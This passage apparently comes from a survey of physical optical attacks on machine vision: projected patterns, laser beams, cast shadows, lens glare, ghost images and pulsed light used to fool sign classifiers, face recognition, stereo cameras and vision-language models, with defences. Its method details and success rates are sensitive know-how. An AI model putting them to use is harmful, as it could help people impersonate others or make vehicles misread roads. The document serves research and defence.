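OPAD computes its pattern for one camera position and one classifier. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked three classifiers with a single pattern. It caused a wrong label in 82.0 percent of trials on ten objects, each photographed at seven combinations of camera angle and zoom. SPAA, a 2022 method that computes a separate pattern for each classifier, did so in 64.7 percent. On four networks that neither method used to compute its patterns, CAPAA's rate was 29 to 58 percent, two to four points higher than SPAA's.

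In November 2026, *VIPA* built a three-dimensional model of each scene from 18 camera positions and optimised the pattern for all of them together. From 20 new positions per scene, one pattern caused a wrong label in 74.9 percent of trials and the attacker's chosen label in 32.0 percent, compared with 56.9 and 18.8 percent for CAPAA. The extra viewpoints account for much of the gain. In a separate experiment on three other scenes, optimising for all 18 views instead of one raised the success rate from 50.7 to 90.9 percent.

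The *VIPA* patterns are faint, but the team measured their visibility against a scene already lit by grey light from the projector, and a bystander could notice that light. The object also has to stay still, because even a slight movement can force the attacker to start again. The cameras were all within 75 centimetres of one test object, an envelope. These conditions are much easier to meet in a laboratory than on a road.

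Other work targets depth estimation, in which a network infers distances from a single image. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) did this without a colour model. They projected each candidate pattern onto furniture in a one-twelfth scale model of a room, photographed the result, and kept adjusting the patterns that brought the estimated depth closest to that of the empty room. The attack needs the network's output but not its weights. The run against the recent model Depth Anything v2 allowed for about 54,000 projections.

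After a computed pattern was projected onto a locker, most of the locker appeared to be as far away as the wall behind it, though its edges remained. The locker scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 (gone) to 1 (fully present). A vehicle or robot that relied on such a depth estimate could drive into the object. But the patterns were conspicuous, and the experiments covered only a few miniature scenes.

### Projection onto faces

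A face is curved and moves, so the attacker has to align the pattern as well as correct its colours. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) matched facial landmarks between the camera and projector views and corrected the colours by projecting test patterns onto a white background. They computed each pattern to work despite shifts, rotations and changes of size, then projected it onto a volunteer's face for about 30 seconds while the volunteer moved naturally.

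In the main test, 25 volunteers tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson. Using patterns computed with full knowledge of the model, 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, two open-source systems. The FaceNet patterns also worked for 15 of the 25 against a commercial system. Ten volunteers tried to avoid being recognised as themselves. All ten succeeded against each open-source system, and seven succeeded against the commercial one. The attack tended to fail when the pattern covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected a face, or when room lighting overpowered the pattern.

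The success rule for impersonation was generous, because one matching image during the 30 seconds was enough. But the match threshold was strict and would accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostor comparisons. Even if the system had checked 900 independent images per attempt, only about 9 percent of attempts would have produced a chance match. The results are far better than those of the Ghost Attack, which reflected an ordinary picture of the target and matched in at most 9.3 percent of frames. The two studies use different measures of success, but a pattern computed against the model clearly has an advantage.

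Recent work has made the equipment smaller. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, used a portable projector whose colours were too poor to calibrate accurately. They computed the patterns in greyscale and kept neighbouring pixels similar to preserve more detail in projection. On five people and five masks or model heads, similarity to the target fell by an average of 14 percent between the digital image and the photograph, and nearly all attempts passed the threshold for a match. The team counted the best of three photographs and used thresholds chosen for overall accuracy, which may be looser than those of a security system. They also tested ten photographs on three commercial services, which gave average match confidence scores of 46 to 81 percent. The paper does not report how many photographs the services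 would have accepted.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, designed their attack to pass liveness detection, since light doesn't cover the face as a mask does. They model the projector's spectrum, daylight, skin reflectance and the camera's image processing. According to their *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker*, misalignment was negligible in 50 physical tests. The skin model uses a reflectance curve for Asian skin only, so other skin tones would probably need a new one. Li (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, reports high success rates against systems that recognize faces by shape, using either depth images or point clouds.

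### Why one defence failed and another seemed to work

*SLAP* tested three defences on its two sign classifiers. SentiNet, a detector of physical attacks, finds the part of an image that most influences the classifier, pastes it onto other images and checks whether the classifier mislabels them. This works well against a printed sticker, which has to concentrate a strong effect in a small area. A projection spreads its effect over the whole sign, and in these tests the influential regions behaved much like those of ordinary signs. SentiNet missed 93 to 100 percent of the attacked frames, depending on the classifier and the light.

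Randomly resizing and padding the image before classification also failed, because the patterns were already designed to work across changes of size and position. It raised the error rate of GTSRB-CNN at 600 lux from 13 to 51 percent, because the resizing itself caused the classifier to make errors.

Adversarial training appeared much more effective. The team retrained both classifiers from scratch, adding digitally attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. At 120 lux, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100 to 20 percent against GTSRB-CNN, and to 0.06 percent against LISA-CNN. Accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than half a percentage point.

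The two tests were not equally hard for the defence, however. SentiNet had to protect the same network for which the team had computed the patterns, while adversarial training replaced that network with a new one, and the team did not compute new patterns against it. According to an appendix to the paper, retraining both classifiers in the ordinary way, with no attacked images, was enough to stop the old patterns, which fooled the retrained networks in 0 percent of frames at every light level. The adversarially trained GTSRB-CNN did worse than the ordinarily retrained version, with errors in 7 to 44 percent of frames.

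New weights alone were therefore enough to defeat the patterns, so the 80-point fall can't be credited to adversarial training. To measure the benefit of that training, the team would have had to attack each retrained network with a pattern computed for it. They acknowledge that they let the defender adapt but not the attacker. Retraining could still hinder an attacker who has only an old copy of the model, though the results on Google's service show that in dim light a pattern can sometimes fool a network it wasn't computed for.

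## Laser beams, spots of light and shadows cast on objects

Several research teams have found that a single laser beam, spot of light or shadow can make a classifier mislabel an object. A computer searches for values of a few properties, such as position, size and colour, that cause an error. The attacker can then recreate the shape with a laser pointer, flashlight or piece of cardboard. Reproducing a computed pattern, which can contain many coloured patches, requires a projector and a colour model.

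### Why a few numbers are enough

A triangular shadow has three corners with two coordinates each, so six numbers fix its outline. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. This difference matters most in a black-box attack, where the attacker doesn't know the model's weights and so can't use them to calculate the gradient for all the values at once. Instead, the attacker has to change one value, submit the image and note how the score changes. Doing this for every value takes 3,072 queries and gives the direction of one small step, whereas the triangle needs only six queries.

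The search also covers far fewer candidates. If each corner sits on a pixel, fewer than 180 million triangles fit in the image, while the number of possible images has more than 7,000 digits. The search also needs enough of those triangles to work. In the shadow experiments described below, it found one that did after about 100 queries on average, so successful triangles can't be rare for most signs.

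These searches need the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and a car doesn't display such scores. A real attacker would probably have to search on a substitute model and hope that the result carried over. A solid shape has no fine detail to blur, so cameras capture it well. But it gives the attacker less control, since one dark triangle can rarely push a classifier towards a label chosen in advance.

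### Adversarial Laser Beam

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, simulated a laser beam as a coloured line across the image. The wavelength, from 380 to 750 nanometres, sets its colour. An angle and an intercept fix where it runs, and two more numbers give its width and intensity. If θ stands for all these numbers, the attacked image is

$$x_\theta=\mathrm{clip}(x+l_\theta)$$

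where *x* is the original image, *l*<sub>θ</sub> is the simulated beam and "clip" cuts off any value above the maximum. The search is greedy, meaning that it accepts any change that helps:

1. The program picks random starting values within limits that a real laser can meet.
2. It chooses one of the numbers and a step size at random, and tries a beam with that number slightly higher or lower.
3. If the classifier's confidence in the correct label does not rise, the program keeps the change.
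4. It stops when the classifier outputs a different label. Otherwise it returns to step 2 until it reaches a limit on the number of steps.
5. If the run fails, the program starts again from new random values, up to 200 times.

The restarts are necessary because a greedy search can get stuck where every small change makes the attack less effective. With a single start, the attack succeeded on 72.8 percent of images. With 200 starts, it succeeded on 95.1 percent and used an average of 834 queries. The test was digital and used 1,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled correctly.

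Many of the errors didn't require a search. The same yellow beam, drawn at 45 degrees across every photograph, caused ResNet-50 to mislabel 58.9 percent of them. A beam one pixel wide, in a different colour and position, caused it to mislabel 30.8 percent. The wrong labels often matched the colour of the light. For example, a king snake under a yellow beam was labelled as corn, and a radio under a red one as a space heater. Green beams raised the share of images labelled "tennis ball" from 0.1 to 2.5 percent.

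### The shadow attack

Shadows remove light, so *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) simulated them differently. It converted each image to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, then multiplied the lightness inside a triangle by a coefficient *k*. In 400 photographs of real shadows, the shaded areas had on average 0.43 times the lightness of the lit areas, while the colour values changed little. The lightness scale follows human perception, so this is a deep shadow, in which a white surface with an original lightness of 90 out of 100 would receive only about a seventh of its former light. The attack therefore needs a single strong light source, as a second lamp would lighten the shadow.

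The team first tried to estimate gradients from small changes to the corners, but the estimates were unreliable. A pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so a tiny movement may change nothing and a slightly larger one may darken several pixels at once. They turned to particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds looking for food:

1. The program creates a swarm of random triangles. Each is a "particle" with six coordinates, *q*<sub>i</sub>, and a velocity, *v*<sub>i</sub>.
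2. It darkens the sign inside each triangle, submits the images and records the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
3. It stores the best triangle that each particle has found so far, *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the best that any particle has found, *g*.
4. It moves every particle towards a mixture of the two and returns to step 2.
5. It stops when the classifier mislabels the sign or the iterations run out. After a failure it starts afresh, up to four times.

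In its standard form, the movement in step 4 is

$$v_i\leftarrow Wv_i+C_1\kappa_1(p_i-q_i)+C_2\kappa_2(g-q_i),\qquad q_i\leftarrow q_i+v_i$$

*W* sets how much of its old velocity a particle keeps, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set how strongly the two best triangles attract it. κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> are random numbers between 0 and 1 that keep the particles from all moving the same way.

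With *k* at 0.43, simulated shadows caused a wrong label on 98.23 percent of the test images from LISA, a collection of US signs, and 90.47 percent of those from GTSRB, a German one. The searches took an average of 91 queries on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. Fainter shadows, with *k* at 0.7, worked less well, succeeding on 72.7 percent of the LISA images and 66.7 percent of the GTSRB ones. Zhong and colleagues used only the 16 most common LISA classes and left out images that were already dark or in shadow.

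For tests with a real camera, the program averaged the classifier's confidence over the original image and ten copies with random changes in perspective, blur, brightness and shadow depth. Once it found a wrong label, it ran a second search for the triangle that made the classifier most confident in that label. Consistent errors matter because a system that takes a majority vote over several frames would discard scattered ones.

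The team also simulated an attacker leaving the cardboard in place while the sun moved. They designed shadows to reach eight German speed limit signs at 8:30 a.m., and the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier read a 30 sign as 80 for two minutes and then as 20 for 45 seconds. An ordinary post or branch could in principle cause a similar daily error by accident.

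### Spots, neon and reflected sunlight

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, replaced the beam with 10 to 50 small spots, each defined by its position and colour. Green spots fooled ResNet-50 on 87.7 percent of ImageNet photographs after an average of 143 queries. They succeeded less often than the beam but needed far fewer queries. *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) uses neon light instead of a laser. *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) covers lasers aimed at traffic lights, whose reflectors scatter the laser light.

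Sunlight washes out the light from most lamps, so *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the sun as its source. A mirror reflects sunlight onto the object, a coloured plastic sheet tints the light and a paper cut-out shapes it. Because the reflected light also comes from the sun, it can be bright enough to show up in daylight. In the earlier example of a sign under 100 units of light, a good mirror could add nearly 100 more.

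The RFLA program places the corners of the shape on a circle so that they always form a valid triangle, rectangle, pentagon or hexagon. It then searches over nine or ten numbers that set the circle, the angles, the colour and the opacity. In digital tests, rectangles fooled six ImageNet classifiers on 98.9 to 99.8 percent of images. These figures overstate what light can do, first because the circle may be as wide as the image, so a rectangle can cover up to half of a square picture. The program also blends the colour in like translucent paint, which can darken a pixel. For example, if a white letter has a red value of 240, an equal blend with pure blue lowers it to 120, whereas blue light would leave it at 240.

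Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, reduced the shape to a circle of plain light defined by three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. Raising an image's lightness doesn't reproduce how light washes out red paint or glints off black lettering, so they trained a neural network to simulate the light, using pairs of images with and without it. They made gradient estimates work by restarting the search wherever the estimate was close to zero. With 120 queries, the circles fooled four sign classifiers on 61 to 82 percent of daytime images and 87 to 99 percent of night-time ones.

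### Tests with real light

| Attack | Objects | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam, indoors (2021) | Banana, conch and stop sign against black | Handheld laser pointers | 100% success |
| Laser beam, outdoors (2021) | Stop sign | Laser pointer | 77.43% success |
| Shadow, outdoors (2022) | One 25 mph sign, with the camera approaching | Sunlight blocked by cardboard | All 220 frames wrong, 211 of them read as 35 |
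| Shadow, indoors (2022) | Four speed limit signs, with the camera approaching | Flashlight in a dark stairwell | 95 to 100% of frames wrong for each sign |
| RFLA (2023) | Six printed photographs, from 2 metres | Sunlight or flashlight | 39 of 48 photographs wrong in sunlight, 42 of 48 by flashlight |
| Natural light (2024) | Four working signs on a campus | Mirror by day, flashlight by night | All four signs misread, by day and by night |

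These experiments confirm that shapes found in simulation also work in front of a camera, but the experiments are much smaller than the digital tests. RFLA's 48 photographs per light source show the same six pictures in eight colours, so they are not 48 independent trials. Duan and colleagues don't report how many photographs their outdoor figure of 77.43 percent is based on. They put the indoor objects against a black background because, they note, ordinary visual noise can cause an untargeted error.

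The moving-camera result is the most relevant to driving because the error persisted as the camera approached the sign. But Zhong and colleagues drew the box around the sign by hand in every outdoor frame and gave the classifier only the crop, so the test doesn't show whether an object detector would have found the shaded sign or whether a car would have acted on the wrong speed limit.

None of the six tests involved a commercial driver-assistance system. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which earlier physical attacks on speed limit signs never succeeded against commercial systems. They suggest that such systems keep a detected sign in memory for a short time, which protects them from errors in single frames. However, their own stickers, which reflect a car's headlights back at it, stopped two 2024 production cars from recognising a sign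 in 60 and 75 percent of trials. A shadow that causes the same error in nearly every frame might also fool these systems, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Some recent work is still entirely digital. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, for example, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied simulated shadows, patches of light and obstructions on signs.

### Vision-language models

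The classifiers in these tests choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models connect images with text, so they can also describe a scene or answer questions about it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested these models with a coloured triangle of light. Its method, MSLA, searches over nine numbers that define the triangle: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, three for the angles that place the corners on the circle, and three for the colour. The triangle is half transparent and covers at most about 5 percent of the image.

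MSLA uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 50 random triangles, selects those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, and combines and randomly alters the numbers that define them to produce the next generation. It also favors triangles that spread the model's confidence over many wrong labels. The search ends when the correct label is no longer the model's top prediction, or after 200 generations.

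The team first attacked four versions of CLIP, a model that converts an image and each candidate label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list best matches the image's. They then gave the attacked images to larger models that use the same kinds of image encoder, and GPT-4 graded those models' captions and answers. The table shows some of the results on 300 photographs of everyday scenes, with the 2022 shadow attack for comparison.

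| Model | Task | No attack | Shadow | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Choosing a label | 93% | 79% | 11% |
| EVA-CLIP | Choosing a label | 98% | 95% | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Captions | 72.1% | 71.2% | 56.3% |
| OpenFlamingo | Captions | 70.2% | 67.8% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Questions | 64% | 64% | 26% |
| BLIP-2 | Questions | 63% | 50% | 6% |

All of these figures come from digital tests. For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues shone a flashlight through a coloured sheet and a triangular cut-out, and filmed everyday objects for five to seven seconds. Under the light, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase. These are selected examples, and the paper gives success rates only for individual videos. The models' order of vulnerability also differed from the digital test. OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy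 there but was among the harder models to fool with real light. The models date from 2021 to 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the lighting of the whole picture, but only digitally. Their method, LightD, asks ChatGPT for plausible light colours and a direction, then has an image-generation model called IC-Light redraw the photograph to match. LightD is a white-box attack because it then uses the target model's gradients to adjust first the colours and then every pixel of the image that guides the relighting.

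On 1,000 photographs, LightD lowered BLIP's question-answering accuracy from 86.5 to 58.3 percent and BLIP-2's from 56.8 to 40.3 percent. BLIP-2's caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 1.33 to 0.81. When the program adjusted only the few lighting settings, the score fell no further than 1.14. Most of the drop came from changes to individual pixels, which no simple lamp could reproduce.

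### Whether the marks look natural

Zhong and colleagues argue that people will ignore a shadow because shadows are everywhere, and Hsiao and colleagues argue the same about a patch of sunlight. Zhong and colleagues support this by printing simulated shadows beside real ones, and Hsiao and colleagues by printing their images beside those of earlier attacks. Neither team reports asking observers what they noticed. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), which uses infrared laser spots, objects that people can see a shadow that doesn't fit its surroundings. A sharp triangle on a sign in an open field would look odd, and so would the cardboard that casts it. Shadows with nine edges instead of three raised the attack's success rate on German signs from 90.8 to 97.6 percent, but Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because more complicated outlines look unnatural.

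A laser beam is plainly artificial, and Duan and colleagues concede that it may be easier to see than some stickers. However, the attacker can switch it on just before the camera records the object, which gives a passer-by less time to notice and intervene than a sticker would. To cause an error that lasts through many frames, the attacker has to keep the light on.

Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with an automatic score called NIQE, on which lower means more natural. In the captioning tests, the attacked photographs scored better than the originals on BLIP-2 (8.4 against 9.5) but worse on BLIP (9.8 against 5.8). Because altered pictures can score as more natural than real photographs, NIQE is weak evidence about what people would notice.

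A survey of human observers would be more convincing. Tsuruoka and colleagues asked 50 people to rate signs on a five-point scale from natural to unnatural. Ordinary signs scored 1.81 and signs with stickers from earlier attacks scored 3.69 to 4.19, so people notice some marks that researchers designed to be inconspicuous. The same method would work for shadows and spots of light.

### Retraining and other defences

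The most common defence is to train the classifier on images that contain similar marks. Duan and colleagues added random laser beams to half of the training images. The attack's success rate fell from 95.1 to 77.2 percent and the average number of queries rose from 834 to 2,576, while accuracy on ordinary images increased slightly. Zhong and colleagues did the same with random shadows, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98 to 59 percent on the US signs and from 90 to 74 percent on the German ones. Accuracy on unshaded signs fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

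Hsiao and colleagues trained on images produced by their own attack, and its success rate on daytime signs fell from 61–82 percent to 12–21 percent. Training on the worst cases may well be better than training on random ones, but the attacker in this test had only 120 queries, whereas successful searches against the shadow-trained networks took an average of 465 and 850. A longer search might have restored some of the attack's success here too.

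In the laser and shadow tests, the attacker searched again after the retraining. This makes them fairer than the test of adversarial training in *SLAP*, where the attacker kept using old patterns. But the laser and shadow tests were entirely digital, and each team tested its retrained classifiers only against its own kind of mark, so a network that has learned to ignore shadows may still be vulnerable to laser beams.

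Hsiao and colleagues tried cleaning up the image before classification with JPEG compression, random resizing or a neural network that removes adversarial noise, but none changed the attack's success rate by more than six percentage points. All three methods are better suited to faint, finely detailed perturbations than to a large solid patch.

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) criticises existing defences for requiring retraining of the recognition model, and proposes inpainting, which fills in the affected area from its surroundings. Inpainting is difficult on traffic signs because a shadow may cover the only digit that distinguishes one speed limit from another. Tsuruoka and colleagues found a related problem with PatchCleanser, a defence that masks parts of the image in turn, which substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary signs.

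## Bright light aimed into the lens

An attacker can also shine a bright beam into the camera's lens, which can saturate pixels, cause glare, disrupt the automatic exposure or damage the sensor.

Saturation destroys detail in the pixels it affects, while glare, the haze from light scattered in the lens, only lowers contrast. Both disappear when the beam stops.

When a bright light enters the view, automatic exposure shortens the exposure time and lowers the gain, which darkens everything else in the picture. If the camera records a sign's letters at a brightness of 80 and its border at 10, cutting the exposure to a tenth lowers those values to 8 and 1. The camera adjusts over several frames, so the picture is too bright just after the light comes on and too dark just after it goes off. Once the exposure time and gain reach their minimum, any further light saturates the picture.

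Of these effects, only damage is permanent. The lens focuses a laser beam on a few pixels, heating the sensor unevenly, and the resulting stress can destroy those pixels. Yan, Xu and Liu wrote in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that a laser damages a sensor at least ten times faster than it harms a human eye.

### The first tests on car cameras

In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested a Mobileye C2-270, a windscreen camera that warns of collisions and lane departures. They aimed a red laser and four kinds of LED (white, near-ultraviolet and two infrared) at the camera, with the LEDs 50 to 200 centimetres away. They ran some tests in darkness and others in a room lit at 250 lux.

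They first compared the picture's brightness distribution with the light off and on. A correlation of 1 means the two distributions match, and a value near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. The laser lowered the correlation to 0.15. The white LED, at full power and one metre away, lowered it to 0.12 in the dark but only to 0.78 in the lit room.

The researchers then switched each light on suddenly and timed how long the picture stayed disturbed. The white LED disturbed it for 0.4 to 1.7 seconds, and the infrared LEDs for 1.3 to 6 seconds in all but one test. The researchers recorded an infinite time for the laser because the camera did not recover from the beam. They report no damage, so this probably means the picture never settled while the laser was on.

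In one infrared test that Petit and colleagues plot from start to finish, the light was on for about five seconds, and the picture returned to normal 0.3 seconds after it went off. The reported "blinding time" of 5.3 seconds is the sum of the two, so it depends mostly on how long the researchers left the light on. In their survey *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) instead give one to six seconds as the time the camera needs to stabilise, and they omit the laser's infinite time. They also write that the attack works only from 50 to 200 centimetres, but Petit and colleagues tried only those distances, and within that range distance made little difference to the times.

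In a final demonstration, the team played dashcam footage on a tablet in front of the Mobileye and fed the device a simulated speed of 130 km/h. When they turned on the laser, the device stopped reporting the vehicle ahead.

Yan and colleagues placed a camera one metre from a calibration board and aimed a visible LED, a red laser and an infrared LED at the board and at the camera separately. The visible LED hid the centre of the picture when it lit the board, and the whole picture when it shone into the lens. The laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but it blinded the camera for about three seconds when aimed at the lens. Yan and colleagues don't report how long the beam was on, so the three seconds may not be the time the camera took to recover. From within half a metre, a few seconds of laser light burned a black curve into the picture, and the curve remained after the laser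 was turned off.

The infrared LED had no effect, although the Mobileye had reacted to the same wavelength, 850 nanometres, for up to 5.5 seconds. Yan and colleagues assume that a filter in their camera blocked the light, which could explain the difference, but they did not check. They tested only one camera, so their result doesn't show that infrared light is harmless to car cameras in general.

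Petit and colleagues proposed several countermeasures but tested none. A second camera with an overlapping view would help more against a laser, whose beam was only 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre, than against a broad lamp. If the camera needs infrared light to see at night, a removable infrared filter would work only by day. Lenses that darken under intense light would leave the picture unchanged in dim conditions.

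### Ghost images

Blinding a camera is a crude attack that the system can often detect. *GhostImage* instead used light in the lens to place a chosen picture in the frame. The projector's light reflects inside the lens and forms a "ghost", a patch shaped like the lens aperture, away from the projector's own position in the picture. The ghost can therefore cover a road sign without the projector standing in front of the sign.

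The team moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and found that the light, the centre of the picture and any given ghost always lie on one line. If *A* is the position of the light in the picture, *O* the centre and *G* the ghost, then

$$G=O-\frac{A-O}{r}$$

where *r* is constant for each ghost. With *r* at 1.5, a light 300 pixels to the right of the centre produces a ghost 200 pixels to the left. The light may even lie outside the frame. An attacker who owns the same model of camera can measure *r* and work out where to stand.

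A flashlight produces a plain patch of colour, but a projector sends out many differently coloured beams, and those that enter the lens form a small picture inside the ghost. The beams spread as they travel, so fewer of them enter the lens from further away. The team's best set-up could produce a picture of 32 by 32 projector pixels at one metre. Each doubling of the distance halves both dimensions, so the picture shrinks to 8 by 8 pixels at four metres.

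The attacker can create an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign, by shrinking a picture of it to the available resolution, or alter a real object by lining the ghost up with it. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can also model how the camera changes the pattern's colours and exposure, then compute a pattern that works with few pixels. Targeted attacks succeeded up to 100 percent of the time at short distances, but the success rate fell sharply further away. Kühr and colleagues put the attack's range at under a metre.

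### False depth in stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures:

$$z=\frac{f\,b}{p_l-p_r}$$

Here *b* is the distance between the lenses, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and *p*<sub>l</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> are the object's horizontal positions in the left and right pictures. If *f* is 1,000 and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, an object nine metres away shifts by 13 pixels and an object one metre away by 120.

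Before it can apply the formula, the software has to decide which points in the two pictures belong together, and it does so by looking for similar shapes and colours. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, exploited this step with two projectors. In one arrangement, the left projector shines into the right lens and the right projector into the left lens. Each picture then contains one dominant glare, and the software matches the two as if they were a single object. If the projectors are *z* away from the camera and *d* apart, the geometry gives a false distance of

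$$z_{\text{false}}=z\,\frac{b}{b+d}$$

With the camera in the example, projectors nine metres away and one metre apart would create an obstacle just under a metre from the lens.

The team's "orbs" attack uses ghosts instead of glare. Even on coated lenses, strong white light leaves a green ghost opposite the lamp, and the software can match the ghosts in the two pictures. Zhou and colleagues found *GhostImage* harder to carry out on such lenses. Their own attack needs only plain light, not a detailed pattern, which helps to explain its longer range. It worked from up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day, and produced false distances between 0.5 and 16 metres.

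The researchers tested the attack on two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone, but not on a car. They had no access to the devices' images or software. In one daytime test, projectors seven metres away made the flying drone detect a nonexistent obstacle half a metre in front of it. The drone's obstacle avoidance overrides its pilot, so a false obstacle could bring it to a sudden stop or push it off course.

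### HDR under steady and pulsed light

A camera that merges several exposures, known as high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, has some protection from a steady beam, because the shortest exposure may stay below saturation near the light. Kühr and colleagues tested this with a real stop sign ten metres away and a laser just below it, aimed into the camera. Without HDR, the object detector missed the sign. With HDR, it found the sign with a confidence of 0.99, almost the same as with the laser off. The laser also caused the detector to report a building as a train, with a confidence above 0.96, with or without HDR. The test used a single scene, so it does not show how often HDR helps.

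The protection depends on steady light. The 2026 attack by Domeke and colleagues, called FLASH, uses pulsed light to corrupt the merging itself.

To merge exposures, software can divide each reading by its exposure time. If the light is steady, every exposure gives the same estimate of the scene's brightness. One commercial sensor takes exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A dark object that reads 64 in the longest exposure would read 8 in the middle one and 1 in the shortest. Dividing each reading by its exposure time gives about 1.3 units per millisecond.

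Suppose a pulse during the longest exposure raises the reading from 64 to the maximum of 255. That exposure now gives an estimate of 5.1, and the average of the three roughly doubles. Tone mapping, which fits the scene's range of brightness into the finished picture, may then darken the whole picture as if the scene were that bright. Many programs instead discard saturated readings. That leaves only the 8 and the 1, which contain little more than noise, so the object can come out almost black. The team derived these explanations for the darkening from a mathematical model and could not observe the merging inside commercial cameras.

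The attacker doesn't need to synchronise the pulses with the camera. A long exposure is more likely than a short one to record a pulse, and if the pulse rate is a multiple of the frame rate, roughly the same pattern appears in every frame.

The team tested seven cameras indoors in very dim light, with a flashlight two metres from the lens. For comparison, they recorded each camera with no added light, with steady light that was equally bright at the camera, and with flashes at random frequencies.

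| Camera | Median change in brightness from steady light | Frames at least 80% darker than under steady light | Frames at least 80% darker than under random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | 0% |
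| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | 0% |

The iPhone alternated between very dark frames and frames much brighter than under steady light. On the onn camera, overall brightness barely changed, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 48.8 percent.

These percentages measure darkening relative to another light, not the undisturbed scene. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashes and 9.0 under FLASH. A frame as dark as the undisturbed scene would therefore be more than 80 percent darker than one under steady light. The medians are also hard to reconcile with the 42.6 percent fall in the table, unless brightness varied widely during the recordings.

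The Wyze camera's behaviour is clearer evidence. It switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when a scene is too dark, in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the 20 trials with steady light or random flashes.

The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, and 27 to 30 percent of its frames lost at least half their brightness. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures, perhaps through its exposure control. Much darker frames were rare on this camera, which supports the team's view that merging makes the effect worse, but comparing seven different devices can't isolate the cause. A stronger test would switch HDR on and off in the same camera.

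FLASH is mainly a threat at night. On the iPhone, it changed median brightness by 60 units in complete darkness, but by only 6 units at 27 lux, which is far dimmer than an office. In simulated daylight, the change stayed below about 8 percent even at close range.

### A parked car running OpenPilot

The eighth platform was a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The team mounted it in a parked car outdoors and placed the flashlight three metres in front of the camera, at the same height. The display showed a green planned path when the road was clear, a red blocked path when an object was ahead, and neither under FLASH.

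In the recorded video, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames. In the worst frame, its contrast-to-noise ratio against the background fell by 90.8 percent. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, amid glare. Some frames also had a dark horizontal band, which pulsed light can cause in a rolling-shutter camera even without HDR.

This test compared FLASH only with the lamp off, so a steady lamp three metres away might also have removed the path from the display. The team did not observe OpenPilot's internal state and makes no claim about how a moving car would respond. A car with radar or lidar might still detect the cone.

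### Rejecting the corrupted exposure

Domeke and colleagues also built a defence that compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference, discards any that deviates too far and merges the rest. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it found every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.5 to 12.6 percent.

The test favoured the defence because the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures. A real pulse train could reach several. An ordinary change in lighting, such as a passing headlamp, could also trigger a false rejection. Discarding the long exposure loses most of the detail in dark areas, so the defence restores overall brightness better than it restores the scene. The prototype, which the team had not optimised, added 109 milliseconds per picture, longer than three frames at 30 frames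 per second.

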